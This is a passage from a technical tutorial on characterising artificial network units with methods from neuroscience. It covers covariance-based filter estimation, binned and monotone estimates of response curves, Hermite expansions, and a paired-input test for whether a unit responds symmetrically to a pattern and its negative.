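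The labels are still unreliable if the average is left in. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when the projection z is above −1, and 0 otherwise. Increasing z never lowers the unit's activation, but the direction's coefficient in M is −0.24, because all the inputs that fail to activate the unit lie far from zero. According to Samengo and Gollisch, labelling directions as excitatory or suppressive by their eigenvalues makes sense only for directions perpendicular to the average.

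The remedy is to remove the average's direction from the inputs before computing the covariance. With â as the average scaled to length one, each input becomes

x′ = x − (â·x)â

If the average is accurate, removing it leaves a ReLU unit with no outlying eigenvalues. This is correct, because the average already gives the unit's only filter. Schwartz and colleagues demonstrated this for their model simple cell. After they removed the average, 47 eigenvalues were scattered around 1, with unstructured eigenvectors. They left out the 48th, which was zero because of the removal.

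The estimated relevant subspace is spanned by the average and the eigenvectors that stand out. If the average fails the shuffling test from the previous section, it is probably noise, so there is no reason to remove its direction or include it in the subspace.

### Which eigenvalues stand out?

With finite data, the irrelevant eigenvalues scatter around the baseline. For a ReLU unit with 784 pixels and 10,000 inputs, sampling noise alone produces eigenvalues of M up to about 0.4, as large as the true coefficient. The noise also raises the filter's eigenvalue, to about 0.6, so it would still stand out.

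The tutorial by Schwartz and colleagues describes a test that finds the relevant directions one at a time. For a network unit, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the activations among the inputs, repeat the whole analysis, and record the largest and smallest eigenvalues.
2. Do this 1,000 times to find the range in which 95% of the largest and smallest values fall.
3. If the real extremes lie within that range, stop. Otherwise, accept the eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies furthest outside it.
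4. Remove that direction from every input and start again with one dimension fewer.

The repetition is necessary because the range of chance eigenvalues depends on the number of dimensions. In one example from the tutorial, the test rejected the hypothesis of no suppressive directions, then rejected the hypothesis of two, and accepted the hypothesis of four.

Samengo and Gollisch use a variant that also works for non-Gaussian spherical inputs. It rotates each spike-triggered input by a random amount within the dimensions still under test, instead of shuffling. In their 20-dimensional example, the two relevant eigenvalues were obvious by eye with 5,000 spikes but could not be picked out by eye with 23. The test identified both with only 50 spikes.

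The number of directions that pass is a lower limit. Schwartz and colleagues warn that sampling error can hide a weak filter, which a larger data set may reveal.

### Why the covariance needs more data

An average of 784-pixel inputs has 784 entries, while M has 307,720 distinct entries. The researcher needs only a few eigenvectors, so not every entry has to be estimated accurately. But M is much more sensitive to individual inputs than the average is.

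Among 1,000 white-noise inputs, the strongest activation of a ReLU unit is typically about 3.2, or 2.8 above the mean. A 784-pixel noise image has a squared length of about 784, so this one image adds a term to M with an eigenvalue of about 2.8 × 784/1,000 = 2.2, more than five times the 0.40 that comes from the filter. The leading eigenvector then tends to resemble a single noise image, which makes the covariance useless for finding the filter at this sample size. The same image adds a vector of length 0.08 to the activation-weighted average, compared with 0.5 for the part along the filter, and the average already has a cosine of about 0.70 with the filter.

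With much more data, the gap narrows but doesn't close. The squared tangent of the angle between the estimate and the true filter is then about 1.4d/N for the average of a ReLU unit and 6.4d/N for its covariance, so the covariance needs nearly five times as many inputs for the same accuracy. Symmetric units need fewer inputs because their coefficients are larger relative to the noise. The covariance of |z| needs only about 1.3 times as many inputs as the average of ReLU(z).

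Schwartz and colleagues give a rule of thumb from experiments on the primary visual cortex: a good characterisation typically took at least 100 spikes per dimension, which would be 78,400 spikes for 784 pixels. For other cells they recommend a pilot experiment, in which the researcher measures how much the estimated filter varies between random subsets of the data and extrapolates to larger numbers of spikes. The extrapolation works because the angular error, once small, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes per dimension.

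Running an artificial network on more inputs takes little compute, but the size of the matrix M can be a harder limit. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so M would fill about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Restricting the noise to the patch of the image that a unit receives input from makes M much smaller for units in early layers.

### The eigenvectors are not the filters

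The covariance can be used to find the relevant subspace, but generally not the directions within it that the unit uses. In the energy model, rotating both filters within their plane leaves z₁² + z₂² unchanged, so both eigenvalues are equal and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid eigenvectors. Software returns an arbitrary pair, and another set of noise images is likely to give a different pair.

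Unequal eigenvalues don't solve the problem, because the eigenvectors of M are always perpendicular and a unit's filters need not be. Take a unit that reads three neighbouring pixels and computes

(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)²

Its two filters, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), are small edge detectors. The eigenvectors of its M are (1, −2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalues 6 and 2, and neither looks like a filter of the unit. But the same activation can also be written as

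½(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)² + ½(x₁ − x₃)²

The two formulas give the same output for every possible input, so no recording can distinguish them, and choosing between them requires an extra assumption.

*Subunit models* supply one. They assume that the first stage applies the same filter at several positions, as a convolutional layer does, and that a second stage combines the results. In the example, the unit would apply a two-pixel filter (a, b) at both positions, square each response and add the squares. Matching the entries of M requires a² = 1 and ab = −1, so the filter must be (1, −1) or its negative. The eigenvectors (1, −2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are not shifted copies of each other, so the assumption rules them out.

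In *Convolutional Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis for Neural Subunit Models*, Wu, Park and Pillow (2015) turned this idea into a general method that decomposes the average and the covariance together. They proved that the decomposition is identifiable under mild assumptions. On recordings from macaque visual cortex, the method predicted responses almost as well as a full maximum-likelihood fit, with much less computation. The subunit model holds by construction for a channel that averages the output of one first-layer filter over neighbouring positions, but for a deeper unit it is only a guess about how the unit works.

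If the nonlinearity has a threshold or a kink, the response function can contain information about the individual filters. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(k₁·x) + ReLU(k₂·x) with filters of equal length. The average then gives the direction k₁ + k₂, and the covariance adds k₁ − k₂. Neither direction is a filter, but a plot of the activation over the plane they span would show a crease where each ReLU switches on, perpendicular to that ReLU's filter. Samengo and Gollisch mention studies that looked for such structure by clustering the spike-triggered inputs within the subspace. The clusters probably correspond to pathways in the retina.

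Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck argue that "the" filters of a cell are no longer meaningful once more than one direction matters, and that only the full nonlinear mapping within the relevant subspace describes the cell completely.

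## How is the response curve estimated once the direction is known?

Once the filter is known, a researcher can plot each input's activation against its projection onto the filter, and the scatter plot approximates the response curve. The plot is easy to make, but its accuracy is harder to judge because a small error in the filter makes almost any curve look straighter or shallower than it is.

### Binned averages

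The simplest estimator has three steps:

1. Scale the estimated filter k̂ to length one and compute the projection k̂·x for every input.
2. Divide the range of projections into bins.
3. Average the activations in each bin.

Chichilnisky used this method because spike counts are small whole numbers, so many of the points in a plain scatter plot would overlap.

Neuroscientists often describe the same calculation as a ratio of two histograms. It follows from Bayes' rule:

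P(spike | z) = P(spike) · P(z | spike) / P(z)

The researcher makes one histogram of the projections of the inputs that caused spikes and another of the projections of all inputs, then divides the first by the second. *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* (Williamson, Sahani and Pillow, 2015) shows that this ratio equals the binned average. If a bin contains n of the N inputs, and those n inputs caused s of the S spikes, Bayes' rule gives (S/N) · (s/S) / (n/N). This simplifies to s/n, the mean number of spikes per input in that bin. When activations can be negative, dividing by their total S causes the same problem as it did for the activation-weighted average, so averaging the activations in each bin directly is safer.

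The accuracy of the estimated curve depends on the number of bins. Williamson and colleagues simulated a neuron with a sigmoid curve and estimated that curve from 1,000 stimuli and 200 spikes. With 80 bins the estimate was jagged. With 5 bins it missed the sigmoid's shape, even when they had plenty of data. A network unit has no spiking noise, so its curve can be estimated with narrower bins, but wide bins still distort it. For a ReLU unit, the average response in a bin from −0.25 to 0.25 is about 0.06, although the true response at the bin's centre is 0, so the kink looks rounded.

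When bins have equal width, the outer ones are the least reliable because they contain the fewest inputs. Under white noise, only about 13 of 10,000 inputs have a projection above 3. *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation*, a study of how worms react to touch, used ten bins of equal width, calculated an error for each and gave bins with larger errors less weight when fitting a curve. *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Impulse Responses to Figure Motion in Optic Flow Neurons* instead used bins with equal numbers of data points, which makes the averages similarly reliable but the outermost bins very wide.

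Researchers who can choose the inputs don't need bins at all. They can take a noise image x and replace its projection with any value z:

x′ = x − (k̂·x)k̂ + z k̂

In white noise, an image's projection onto the direction is independent of the rest of the image. Averaging the unit's activation over a few hundred noise images whose projection is set to z therefore estimates the response curve at exactly z, even if that value would rarely occur by chance.

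### Smooth and monotone curves

A *kernel smoother* replaces the bins with a sliding weighted average. To estimate the curve at z, it averages all the activations, giving most weight to inputs whose projections are close to z. *Retinal adaptation and invariance to changes in higher-order stimulus statistics* (Tkačik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) used kernel smoothing to estimate the one-dimensional curves of salamander ganglion cells. *Splines* join short polynomial pieces smoothly. *Gaussian-process regression* treats the curve as a random smooth function and gives an uncertainty band, which *Bayesian efficient coding* computed for the fly neuron H1. That paper modelled the logarithm of the firing rate, so the estimated curve can never be negative. For a unit with negative activations, the Gaussian process has to model the curve directly.

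A formula with a few parameters is easier to report than a free curve. Chichilnisky fitted αC(βz + γ), where C is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Here α is the maximum firing rate, β is the sensitivity and γ sets the rate when there is no stimulus. However, the chosen formula may be wrong. *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* assumed an exponential curve and then compared it with the direct estimate. The direct estimate looked exponential for some cells but grew more slowly for others.

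*Monotone regression*, also called isotonic regression, assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the inputs by projection, and wherever an activation is lower than the one before it, it replaces both with their mean, repeating this until no decreases remain. For example, the activations 1, 3, 2, 4 become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4. This method requires no bin width. *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (Kakade, Kanade and colleagues, 2011) uses it in algorithms that estimate both the filter and the curve. *Convergence guarantee for the sparse monotone single index model* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2021) alternates between improving the filter and refitting a monotone curve. It proves that the curve's error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of inputs, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand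 times as much data.

The monotonicity assumption rules out every symmetric unit except a constant one, and the method does not detect when the assumption is wrong. For the unit z² under white noise, the best non-decreasing curve is flat at 0.71 up to z = 0.84 and follows z² from there. This curve looks like the response of a unit with a threshold that ignores negative projections. A researcher should therefore look at the binned averages before imposing monotonicity.

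### Two filters at once

A unit with two filters has a response surface instead of a curve, and the bins become the cells of a grid. With 20 bins per axis, one filter needs 20 averages, two need 400 and three need 8,000. Tkačik and colleagues used a 16 × 16 grid for their two-filter models. A 32 × 32 grid changed the predictions only slightly, and a 64 × 64 grid generally made them worse, because too few data fell into each of its 4,096 cells.

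Separate curves for each filter are easier to estimate than the grid, but they can miss a unit's response entirely. If a unit's activation is the product z₁z₂, the curve along either filter is flat at zero, because the other projection is positive as often as it is negative. Only the grid shows that the unit is active when the two projections have the same sign. For the gain-control model from the previous section, Schwartz and colleagues obtained a saddle-shaped surface, in which the excitatory filter raises the firing rate and the suppressive filter lowers it.

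With more than two filters, researchers usually have to assume something about the surface's form. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study of the visual cortex in which pairs of excitatory filters gave elliptical contours, as a weighted sum of squares would, and so did pairs of suppressive filters. The experimenters therefore combined all the excitatory projections into one sum of squares and all the suppressive ones into another, and estimated a surface over those two sums.

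### The Hermite expansion

If the inputs are Gaussian, a few numbers can summarise the curve. The *Hermite polynomials* are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with one another under a bell curve of variance one. In the scaled form that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, use, each also has a mean square of one:

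h₀ = 1

h₁ = z

h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2

h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6

h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

Any curve with a finite mean square is a weighted sum of them, g(z) = Σ aₙhₙ(z). Because they are uncorrelated, each coefficient is an average that the researcher can compute separately:

aₙ = E[g(z) hₙ(z)] ≈ (1/N) Σ yᵢ hₙ(zᵢ)

Ordinary powers of z don't have this property. The correlation between z and z³ is 0.77, so adding a cubic term to an ordinary polynomial fit changes its linear term. In *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs*, Eftekhari, Banerjee and Ritov (2019) use a Hermite expansion of the unknown curve to estimate the filter more precisely.

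| Unit | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.08 |
| \|z\| | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.16 |
| z² | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The first coefficient, a₀, is the mean activation. The squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance, so the linear term accounts for 0.25 of a ReLU unit's variance of 0.34, or 73%. The even-degree terms add up to the even part of the curve, and the odd-degree terms add up to the odd part.

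The two estimators from the previous sections correspond to coefficients in the table. The length of the activation-weighted average is the size of a₁, and the filter's eigenvalue in the activation-weighted covariance is √2 times a₂. Both methods fail on z³ − 3z because it equals √6 h₃, so a₁ and a₂ are zero. Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2025), in *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model*, call the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient the *information exponent*. It is 1 for ReLU(z), 2 for |z| and z², and 3 for z³ − 3z. When they learned the filter and the curve together by gradient descent from a random start, the time needed to get close to the filter grew as dˢ⁻¹ for s ≥ 2, where s is the information exponent and d is the number of input dimensions.

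The expansion is a poor way to draw a curve with a kink. For example, truncating the series for ReLU(z) after degree two gives about 0.5 at z = −3, where the unit outputs 0. Plotting the binned averages and using the coefficients as a summary makes more sense.

### What an inaccurate filter does to the curve

Suppose the estimated filter k̂ and the true filter k both have length one, and their cosine is r. Under white noise, r is also the correlation between the estimated projection ẑ = k̂·x and the true projection z = k·x. The true projection is then

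z = rẑ + √(1 − r²) e

where e is the part of the input that the estimate misses. It is Gaussian with variance one and independent of ẑ. Plotting the activation against ẑ therefore gives the average of g(rẑ + √(1 − r²) e) over e. This is the true curve stretched horizontally by 1/r and blurred. *On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow* (2023) derives the equivalent for several filters, with a matrix of correlations in place of r.

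In the Hermite expansion this distortion becomes very simple. For any number t, the polynomials satisfy

exp(tz − t²/2) = Σ (tⁿ/√n!) hₙ(z)

Now hold ẑ fixed and average both sides over e. Since the average of exp(ct·e) is exp(c²t²/2), with c = √(1 − r²), the left-hand side becomes exp(trẑ − t²r²/2). This is the original expression with tr in place of t and ẑ in place of z, so it equals Σ (tⁿrⁿ/√n!) hₙ(ẑ). Matching the powers of t gives

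E[hₙ(z) | ẑ] = rⁿ hₙ(ẑ)

So the degree-n coefficient of the estimated curve is rⁿaₙ. Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer's equations also imply that the learned coefficient settles at rⁿaₙ if the direction is held fixed at correlation r.

At r = 0.8, the linear term keeps 80% of its size, the quadratic term 64%, the cubic 51% and the quartic 41%, so curvature shrinks faster than slope.

| Unit | True value at 0 | Estimate at 0 | True value at 2 | Estimate at 2 |
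|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0 | 0.24 | 2 | 1.60 |
| \|z\| | 0 | 0.48 | 2 | 1.60 |
| z² | 0 | 0.36 | 4 | 2.92 |

The ReLU unit appears to have a smooth bend instead of a kink and to respond weakly at zero. Using more inputs to estimate the curve alone would give a more precise estimate of the wrong curve, so the filter estimate has to be improved first.

One way to improve the estimate is to set the filter to zero at pixels that probably don't affect the unit. *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells* did this by fitting a Gaussian to each cell's receptive field and zeroing the filter outside it before computing the output curve. For a ReLU unit with 784 pixels and 1,000 inputs, the activation-weighted average has a cosine of 0.70 with the true filter, so the quadratic term of the estimated curve is only about half its true size. If the unit is known to depend only on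 a 7 × 7 patch, restricting the average to that patch raises the cosine to 0.97 and the quadratic term to 94% of its true size.

Another option is to estimate r and correct for it. If two filters come from separate halves of the data, their errors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the cosine between the filters is about r². A cosine of 0.64 therefore gives an estimate of r = 0.8. Dividing each degree-n coefficient by rⁿ undoes the shrinkage but amplifies sampling noise, most of all in the high-degree terms. The third option is to alternate between refining the filter and refining the curve, as Dai and colleagues do.

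### Fitting and testing on separate data

Chichilnisky mentions in passing that it is sometimes important to estimate the filter and the curve from separate recordings. An activation-weighted average gives the most weight to the inputs with the strongest activations, so those inputs tend to have large projections onto the average even if it is the wrong filter.

The symmetric unit z², whose average is pure noise, gave an almost flat curve on fresh inputs. On the 10,000 inputs of 784 pixels that produced the average, its activation rises by about 0.37 for each unit of projection, so the response falsely appears asymmetric. Estimating the filter from half the data and the curve from the other half prevents this. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results, as Eftekhari and colleagues suggest for their own estimates, recovers some of the lost precision.

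A third set of inputs should test the finished model. The usual score is the *variance explained*:

1 − Σ (yᵢ − ĝ(ẑᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

This score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. Tkačik and colleagues instead reported the correlation between predicted and measured firing rates. Correlation is more lenient, since predictions that are all double the measured rates still have a correlation of 1. *Dynamics of cortical contrast adaptation predict perception of signals in noise* used ten-fold cross-validation to make better use of limited recordings. It fitted the filter and then the curve on 90% of the trials, tested them on the other 10%, and repeated this with a different tenth each time.

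A neuron's response varies between repeats of the same stimulus, so it is hard to know how accurately a good model should predict it. Chichilnisky's model predicted one ganglion cell's spike counts on a new noise sequence with an error of 0.384 spikes per time bin. Averaging the cell's responses to nine earlier repeats of the sequence gave an error of 0.382, so a better model could have explained almost nothing more. A network unit gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so a complete description would explain 100% of the variance in its activation.

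### Reading the spread within bins

If the filter is exact and the unit depends on nothing else, all the activations in a narrow bin are nearly equal. The width of the bin causes some spread. For example, on the rising arm of ReLU(z), activations in a bin of width 0.25 have a standard deviation of 0.07. Any further scatter around the response curve comes from a direction missing from the model or from error in the filter.

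Even when a unit has a single filter, error in estimating that filter can leave a lot of scatter around the curve. At r = 0.8, the best possible curve explains only 57% of the variance for ReLU(z), 41% for z² and 37% for |z|. To tell whether scatter comes from filter error or a missing direction, a researcher can re-estimate the filter from several times as many inputs, which reduces only the scatter from filter error. For a complex cell that sums two squares, a curve along one of its two perpendicular filters explains 50% of the variance however much data is used.

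*Computation in a single neuron* (Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek, 2002) applied this reasoning to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic physical model of how a nerve cell fires. The model has no randomness, so any information about spike times that the projections miss must lie elsewhere in the input. Two directions captured a substantial fraction of the information about spike times. A curved two-dimensional description captured 90%, so capturing what a linear-nonlinear model misses does not necessarily require another filter.

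### Simulated units and untrained networks

A further check, which requires no new theory, is to run the whole analysis on a simulated unit with a known filter and curve, using the same inputs as for the real unit. Schwartz and colleagues recommend this for detecting false filters. If the simulated unit has one filter but the analysis finds two, the second is an artefact of the inputs.

Simulation also shows which curves the data can distinguish. The main difference between |z| and z² in the Hermite table is the fourth coefficient, which is −0.16 for |z| and 0 for z². At r = 0.8 the −0.16 shrinks to −0.07, and with 10,000 inputs the random error is about 0.025. Simulated units of the two types are therefore only just distinguishable under these conditions, and a kink in the real unit's curve is weak evidence that its response is |z| rather than z².

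The second check is to analyse the same unit in an untrained copy of the network with random weights. A first-layer ReLU neuron has a perfect ReLU curve in both networks, so its curve is not evidence of learning, though its filter may be.

The same problem occurs with the weighted sum that a second-layer neuron computes before its own ReLU. If the first-layer filters have length one, there are no bias terms, and the second-layer weights are random with mean zero, then on average each Hermite degree contributes the same share of the variance to the sum as it does to a single ReLU. The linear terms combine into one filter, and a straight line along that filter accounts for 73% of the variance before any training. If a one-filter model explains 75% of the variance in the trained network, it fits well almost entirely because of the architecture.

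## How is a symmetric response told from an asymmetric one?

A response curve drawn along an estimated filter often shows whether a unit responds the same way to a pattern and its negative. But any error in the filter distorts the curve, and a unit with several filters has no single curve. A researcher who can choose the inputs can instead compare the unit's activation for each input with its activation for that input's negative, which doesn't require estimating a filter.

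### Three meanings of "symmetric"

As defined earlier, a response is symmetric if f(−x) = f(x) for every input x. Two other properties are also called symmetry and are easily confused with this one.

A response curve can be symmetric about its own peak without being symmetric about zero. The unit exp(−(z − 2)²/2) has a bell-shaped curve that peaks at z = 2, with equal activations at z = 1 and z = 3. But its activation is 1 at z = 2 and about 0.0003 at z = −2, so it responds to a pattern and hardly responds to the pattern's negative.

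An activation function can be even without making the neuron's response symmetric. A first-layer neuron that computes (k·x + 1)² applies an even function, squaring, but the bias of 1 moves the bottom of the curve to z = −1, so the neuron outputs 9 at z = 2 and 1 at z = −2. Conversely, the second-layer neuron from the first section computed the symmetric response |k·x| from ReLUs, which are not even. Knowing the activation function is therefore usually not enough to tell whether a unit's response is symmetric. The exception is when all the first-layer neurons apply an even function to a sum with no bias. Then x and −x produce identical first-layer activations, and every later unit whose only inputs are those activations is symmetric too.

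### Choosing the centre

The negative of x about a centre m is its reflection, 2m − x. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, reflecting a pixel of 0.9 about mid-grey gives 0.1, but reflecting it about a mean image whose value there is 0.4 gives −0.1, which is not a possible brightness. It is easy to choose the wrong centre in a network because a vector of zeros can represent black, mid-grey or the average colour of the training images, depending on how the preprocessing scales the pixels.

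The bell-shaped unit is symmetric about any image whose projection onto the filter is 2, and the neuron (k·x + 1)² is symmetric about any image whose projection is −1. So if a unit has one filter and its curve is symmetric about its peak or trough, its response is symmetric about a different centre.

A misplaced centre can make a symmetric unit look mostly asymmetric. Moving the centre gives the unit z² an odd part, as described in the first section. If the inputs are white noise around an image whose projection is s, the activation is (s + t)², where t is the projection of the noise. The odd part, 2st, has variance 4s², and the even part has variance 2. The odd part therefore accounts for 2% of the total variance at s = 0.1, 33% at s = 0.5 and 67% at s = 1. The last case arises if a researcher uses the mean image as the centre and it lies one standard deviation from grey along the filter.

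The same algebra also works in the other direction. Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven modelling of visual receptive fields*, fitted two kinds of model to 342 neurons in the visual cortex of cats. One was the *generalised quadratic model*, which adds a linear response along one filter to squared responses along others. The linear filter can overlap with a squared one, and the overlap shifts the parabola. With a single filter,

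λz² + βz = λ(z + β/2λ)² − β²/4λ

The unit z² + z is therefore 33% odd about grey but perfectly symmetric about z = −0.5, so calling a unit "partly asymmetric" means little without naming the centre. Almasi and colleagues counted a shift of the centre away from grey as significant only if it improved the model's predictions on held-out recordings.

### The paired-input test

1. Choose a centre m and draw N inputs from a distribution that is symmetric about it, so that x and 2m − x are equally likely.
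2. Run every input and its negative through the network and record both activations.
3. Compute the correlation c between the two lists of activations.
4. The odd part's share of the variance is (1 − c)/2, and the even part's share is (1 + c)/2.

To see why, take the centre as zero. The activation for x is the even part plus the odd part, and the activation for −x is the even part minus the odd part. The two parts are uncorrelated, because their product is an odd function, and its values at x and −x cancel. *DiffImaginE* (2026), a paper that uses an image-generating model to check entity types, includes this as a lemma. Writing V for variance, it follows that

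V[f(x)] = V[f(−x)] = V_even + V_odd

Cov[f(x), f(−x)] = V_even − V_odd

and so c = (V_even − V_odd)/(V_even + V_odd), which rearranges to the shares in step 4. A correlation of 1 means a symmetric response, and −1 means that the response is purely odd apart from a constant.

Statisticians use the same decomposition in *antithetic sampling*, where they estimate the mean of a function from pairs of opposite inputs so that the odd part cancels within each pair. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), this removes the odd part's variance from the estimate but amplifies the even part's. The error is zero for a linear function. The worst case is a symmetric unit, for which the variance is twice that of ordinary sampling with the same number of inputs.

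The test doesn't require a filter or a linear-nonlinear model, and the inputs don't have to be Gaussian. Binary noise also works, because swapping black and white gives an equally likely image. The number of pixels doesn't matter either. For a ReLU unit, 1,000 pairs are enough to measure the odd share to within about 0.6 percentage points, whether the image has 50 pixels or 50,000. By comparison, the activation-weighted average from 1,000 inputs of 784 pixels was still far from the true filter. Because a network unit gives the same activation every time it sees the same input, one pair with clearly different activations is enough to prove that a response is asymmetric, and the odd share then measures how asymmetric it is.

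### An even share does not mean a two-sided response

Here, a unit is *two-sided* if it is active for both a pattern and its negative, and *one-sided* if it is active for at most one of them. The values in this table are exact calculations for white noise of variance one, not measurements from a trained network.

| Unit | c | Odd share | Even share | Two-sided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | −0.47 | 73% | 27% | No |
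| ReLU(z)² | −0.20 | 60% | 40% | No |
| ReLU(z − 1) | −0.10 | 55% | 45% | No |
| ReLU(z − 2) | −0.01 | 51% | 49% | No |
| z if positive, 0.2\|z\| if negative | −0.10 | 55% | 45% | Yes |
| ReLU(z + 1) | −0.92 | 96% | 4% | Only if \|z\| < 1 |
| \|z\| or z² | 1 | 0% | 100% | Yes |

ReLU(z)² is *half-squaring*, which Heeger (1992), in *Half-squaring in responses of cat striate cells*, examines as a description of neurons in the visual cortex.

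The unit ReLU(z − 1) is silent for every negative projection, yet almost half its variance is even. The calculation is short for any one-sided unit. At least one of f(x) and f(−x) is always zero, so their product is always zero, and their covariance is minus the squared mean activation, −μ². Dividing by the variance σ² gives

c = −μ²/σ²

For ReLU(z − 1), the mean is 0.083 and the variance is 0.068, so c is −0.10. Raising the threshold makes the unit active less often and shrinks μ²/σ² towards zero, so the odd share approaches 50% but never falls below it. A unit with an odd share below 50% therefore can't be one-sided, which is the one firm conclusion the test gives about two-sidedness.

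An odd share above 50% doesn't determine how symmetric the response is. The fifth unit in the table responds to the negative pattern a fifth as strongly as to the positive one, and ReLU(z − 1) doesn't respond to the negative pattern at all, yet both have an odd share of 55%.

A scatter plot of f(x) against f(−x) can distinguish a symmetric response from an asymmetric one, and it needs only the paired recordings. For a symmetric unit, the points lie on the diagonal. For ReLU(z − 1), they lie on the two axes, because at least one of the two activations is always zero. For the two-sided unit, they lie on two lines through the origin with slopes of 0.2 and 5. If a unit has one filter, its response curve also shows whether the response is symmetric.

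*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports that simple cells had monotonic response curves and describes this as consistent with sensitivity to polarity (light versus dark). A monotonic curve can't be symmetric about zero unless it is flat. Hermite coefficients estimated along an inaccurate filter exaggerate the odd share, because the error shrinks high-degree terms the most. For ReLU(z), a filter with a cosine of 0.8 to the true one gives an odd share of 83% instead of 73%.

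The odd part's share of the variance also depends on the contrast of the noise. For the unit z² + z and white noise of variance σ², the odd part has variance σ² and the even part has variance 2σ⁴. The odd share is 67% at σ = 0.5, 33% at σ = 1 and 11% at σ = 2. Units such as ReLU(z) and |z| have the same share at every contrast, because scaling the input only scales their activation.

### Units with several filters

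The units z² + z and z₁ + z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of two perpendicular filters, both have an odd share of 33%. Only z² + z is symmetric about a shifted centre, z = −1/2, because no shift removes the slope of z₁ + z₂² along the first filter.

Reversing one projection at a time can locate the asymmetry. For an estimated filter k̂ of length one, the reflected input is

x′ = x − 2(k̂·x)k̂

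White noise is just as likely to produce x′ as x, so the share formula still applies, though the odd share now refers only to changes along k̂. In the gain-control model from the covariance section, if the filters are perpendicular, reversing the sign of the projection onto a suppressive filter leaves the activation unchanged, but reversing the sign of the projection onto the excitatory filter switches the unit on or off.

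This version requires an accurate estimate of the filter. If k̂ has a cosine of 0.8 to the true filter, reversing the projection onto k̂ also changes the size of the true projection, and the symmetric unit |z| gets an odd share of 47%. Full negation avoids this problem because it reverses every direction.

A unit can also be symmetric under full negation but asymmetric along each of its filters. For example, the product z₁z₂ stays the same when both projections change sign, but changes sign when only one of them does. Its averaged response curves are flat, as an earlier section showed, so they don't reveal the asymmetry. Samengo and Gollisch describe a *conditional* curve, which uses only the inputs whose other relevant projections lie near a chosen value. They propose it for deciding which directions are relevant, but it can also reveal this asymmetry. The curve along z₁ rises linearly near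 z₂ = 1 and falls linearly near z₂ = −1. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of projections held fixed.

Almasi and colleagues found a case where assuming that responses are either linear or quadratic was misleading. For one neuron, fitting the generalised quadratic model gave one linear and one quadratic filter. Fitting their *nonlinear input model*, which estimates the shape of each curve from the data, instead gave two filters whose responses were close to ReLUs. Both descriptions are possible because a sum of two ReLUs has an odd part that is linear and an even part that a quadratic can approximate. For another neuron, the quadratic model needed three filters, while the nonlinear input model needed only two, with unequal responses to opposite polarities. The nonlinear input model predicted held-out responses at least as well as the quadratic model for 95% of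 the neurons.

### Inferring symmetry from the average and the covariance

The activation-weighted average and covariance also provide evidence about symmetry, without requiring paired inputs. Schwartz's lecture slides, *Spike-Triggered Approaches* (2016), present the usual rule that an asymmetric response shows up in the average and a symmetric one only in the covariance.

The rule is right that an average that passes the shuffling test is evidence of asymmetry, because only the odd part of the response contributes to the average when the inputs are distributed symmetrically. The other half of the rule can fail, as these calculations for white noise show. The covariance column gives the coefficient along the filter in M, the matrix defined earlier.

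| Unit | Average | Covariance | Odd share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 73% |
| z² | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| z² + z³ − 3z | 0 | 2 | 75% |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The unit z² + z³ − 3z has the same average and covariance as z², so the rule would classify it as symmetric, but its activation is 6 at z = 2 and 2 at z = −2. The last two units have zero average and no change in covariance, so neither method can find their filter. The paired-input test gives c = −1 for the odd one and c = 1 for the even one.

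These polynomials are, up to scaling, terms of the Hermite expansion, and a trained unit is unlikely to match one exactly. A more natural example is a unit that responds only to intermediate contrasts, outputting 1 when |z| is between 0.5 and about 1.61, and 0 otherwise. The response is symmetric, so its average is zero. Its covariance is also zero, because the inputs that activate the unit have the same variance along the filter as the noise as a whole.

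The cancellations for z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3 hold only when the noise has variance one, so repeating the measurement at a different contrast reveals both polynomials.

With limited data, an average can also seem absent when the odd part is small but not zero. For example, if a two-sided unit has slopes of 1 and 0.8 on its two arms, its average over 1,000 inputs of 784 pixels each is barely longer than chance alone would make it, so the shuffling test would probably miss it. With 1,000 pairs, the paired-input test gives an odd share of about 3.3%, with a random error of only 0.1 percentage points.

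### Gratings and the F1/F0 ratio

A single image can't show whether a neuron's response is symmetric, though experimenters often describe a neuron by the image it responds to most strongly. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) points out that maximising the activation of a simple cell and of a complex cell produces the same kind of image, a single striped patch. The complex cell would respond just as strongly if the stripes moved, but the image doesn't show this.

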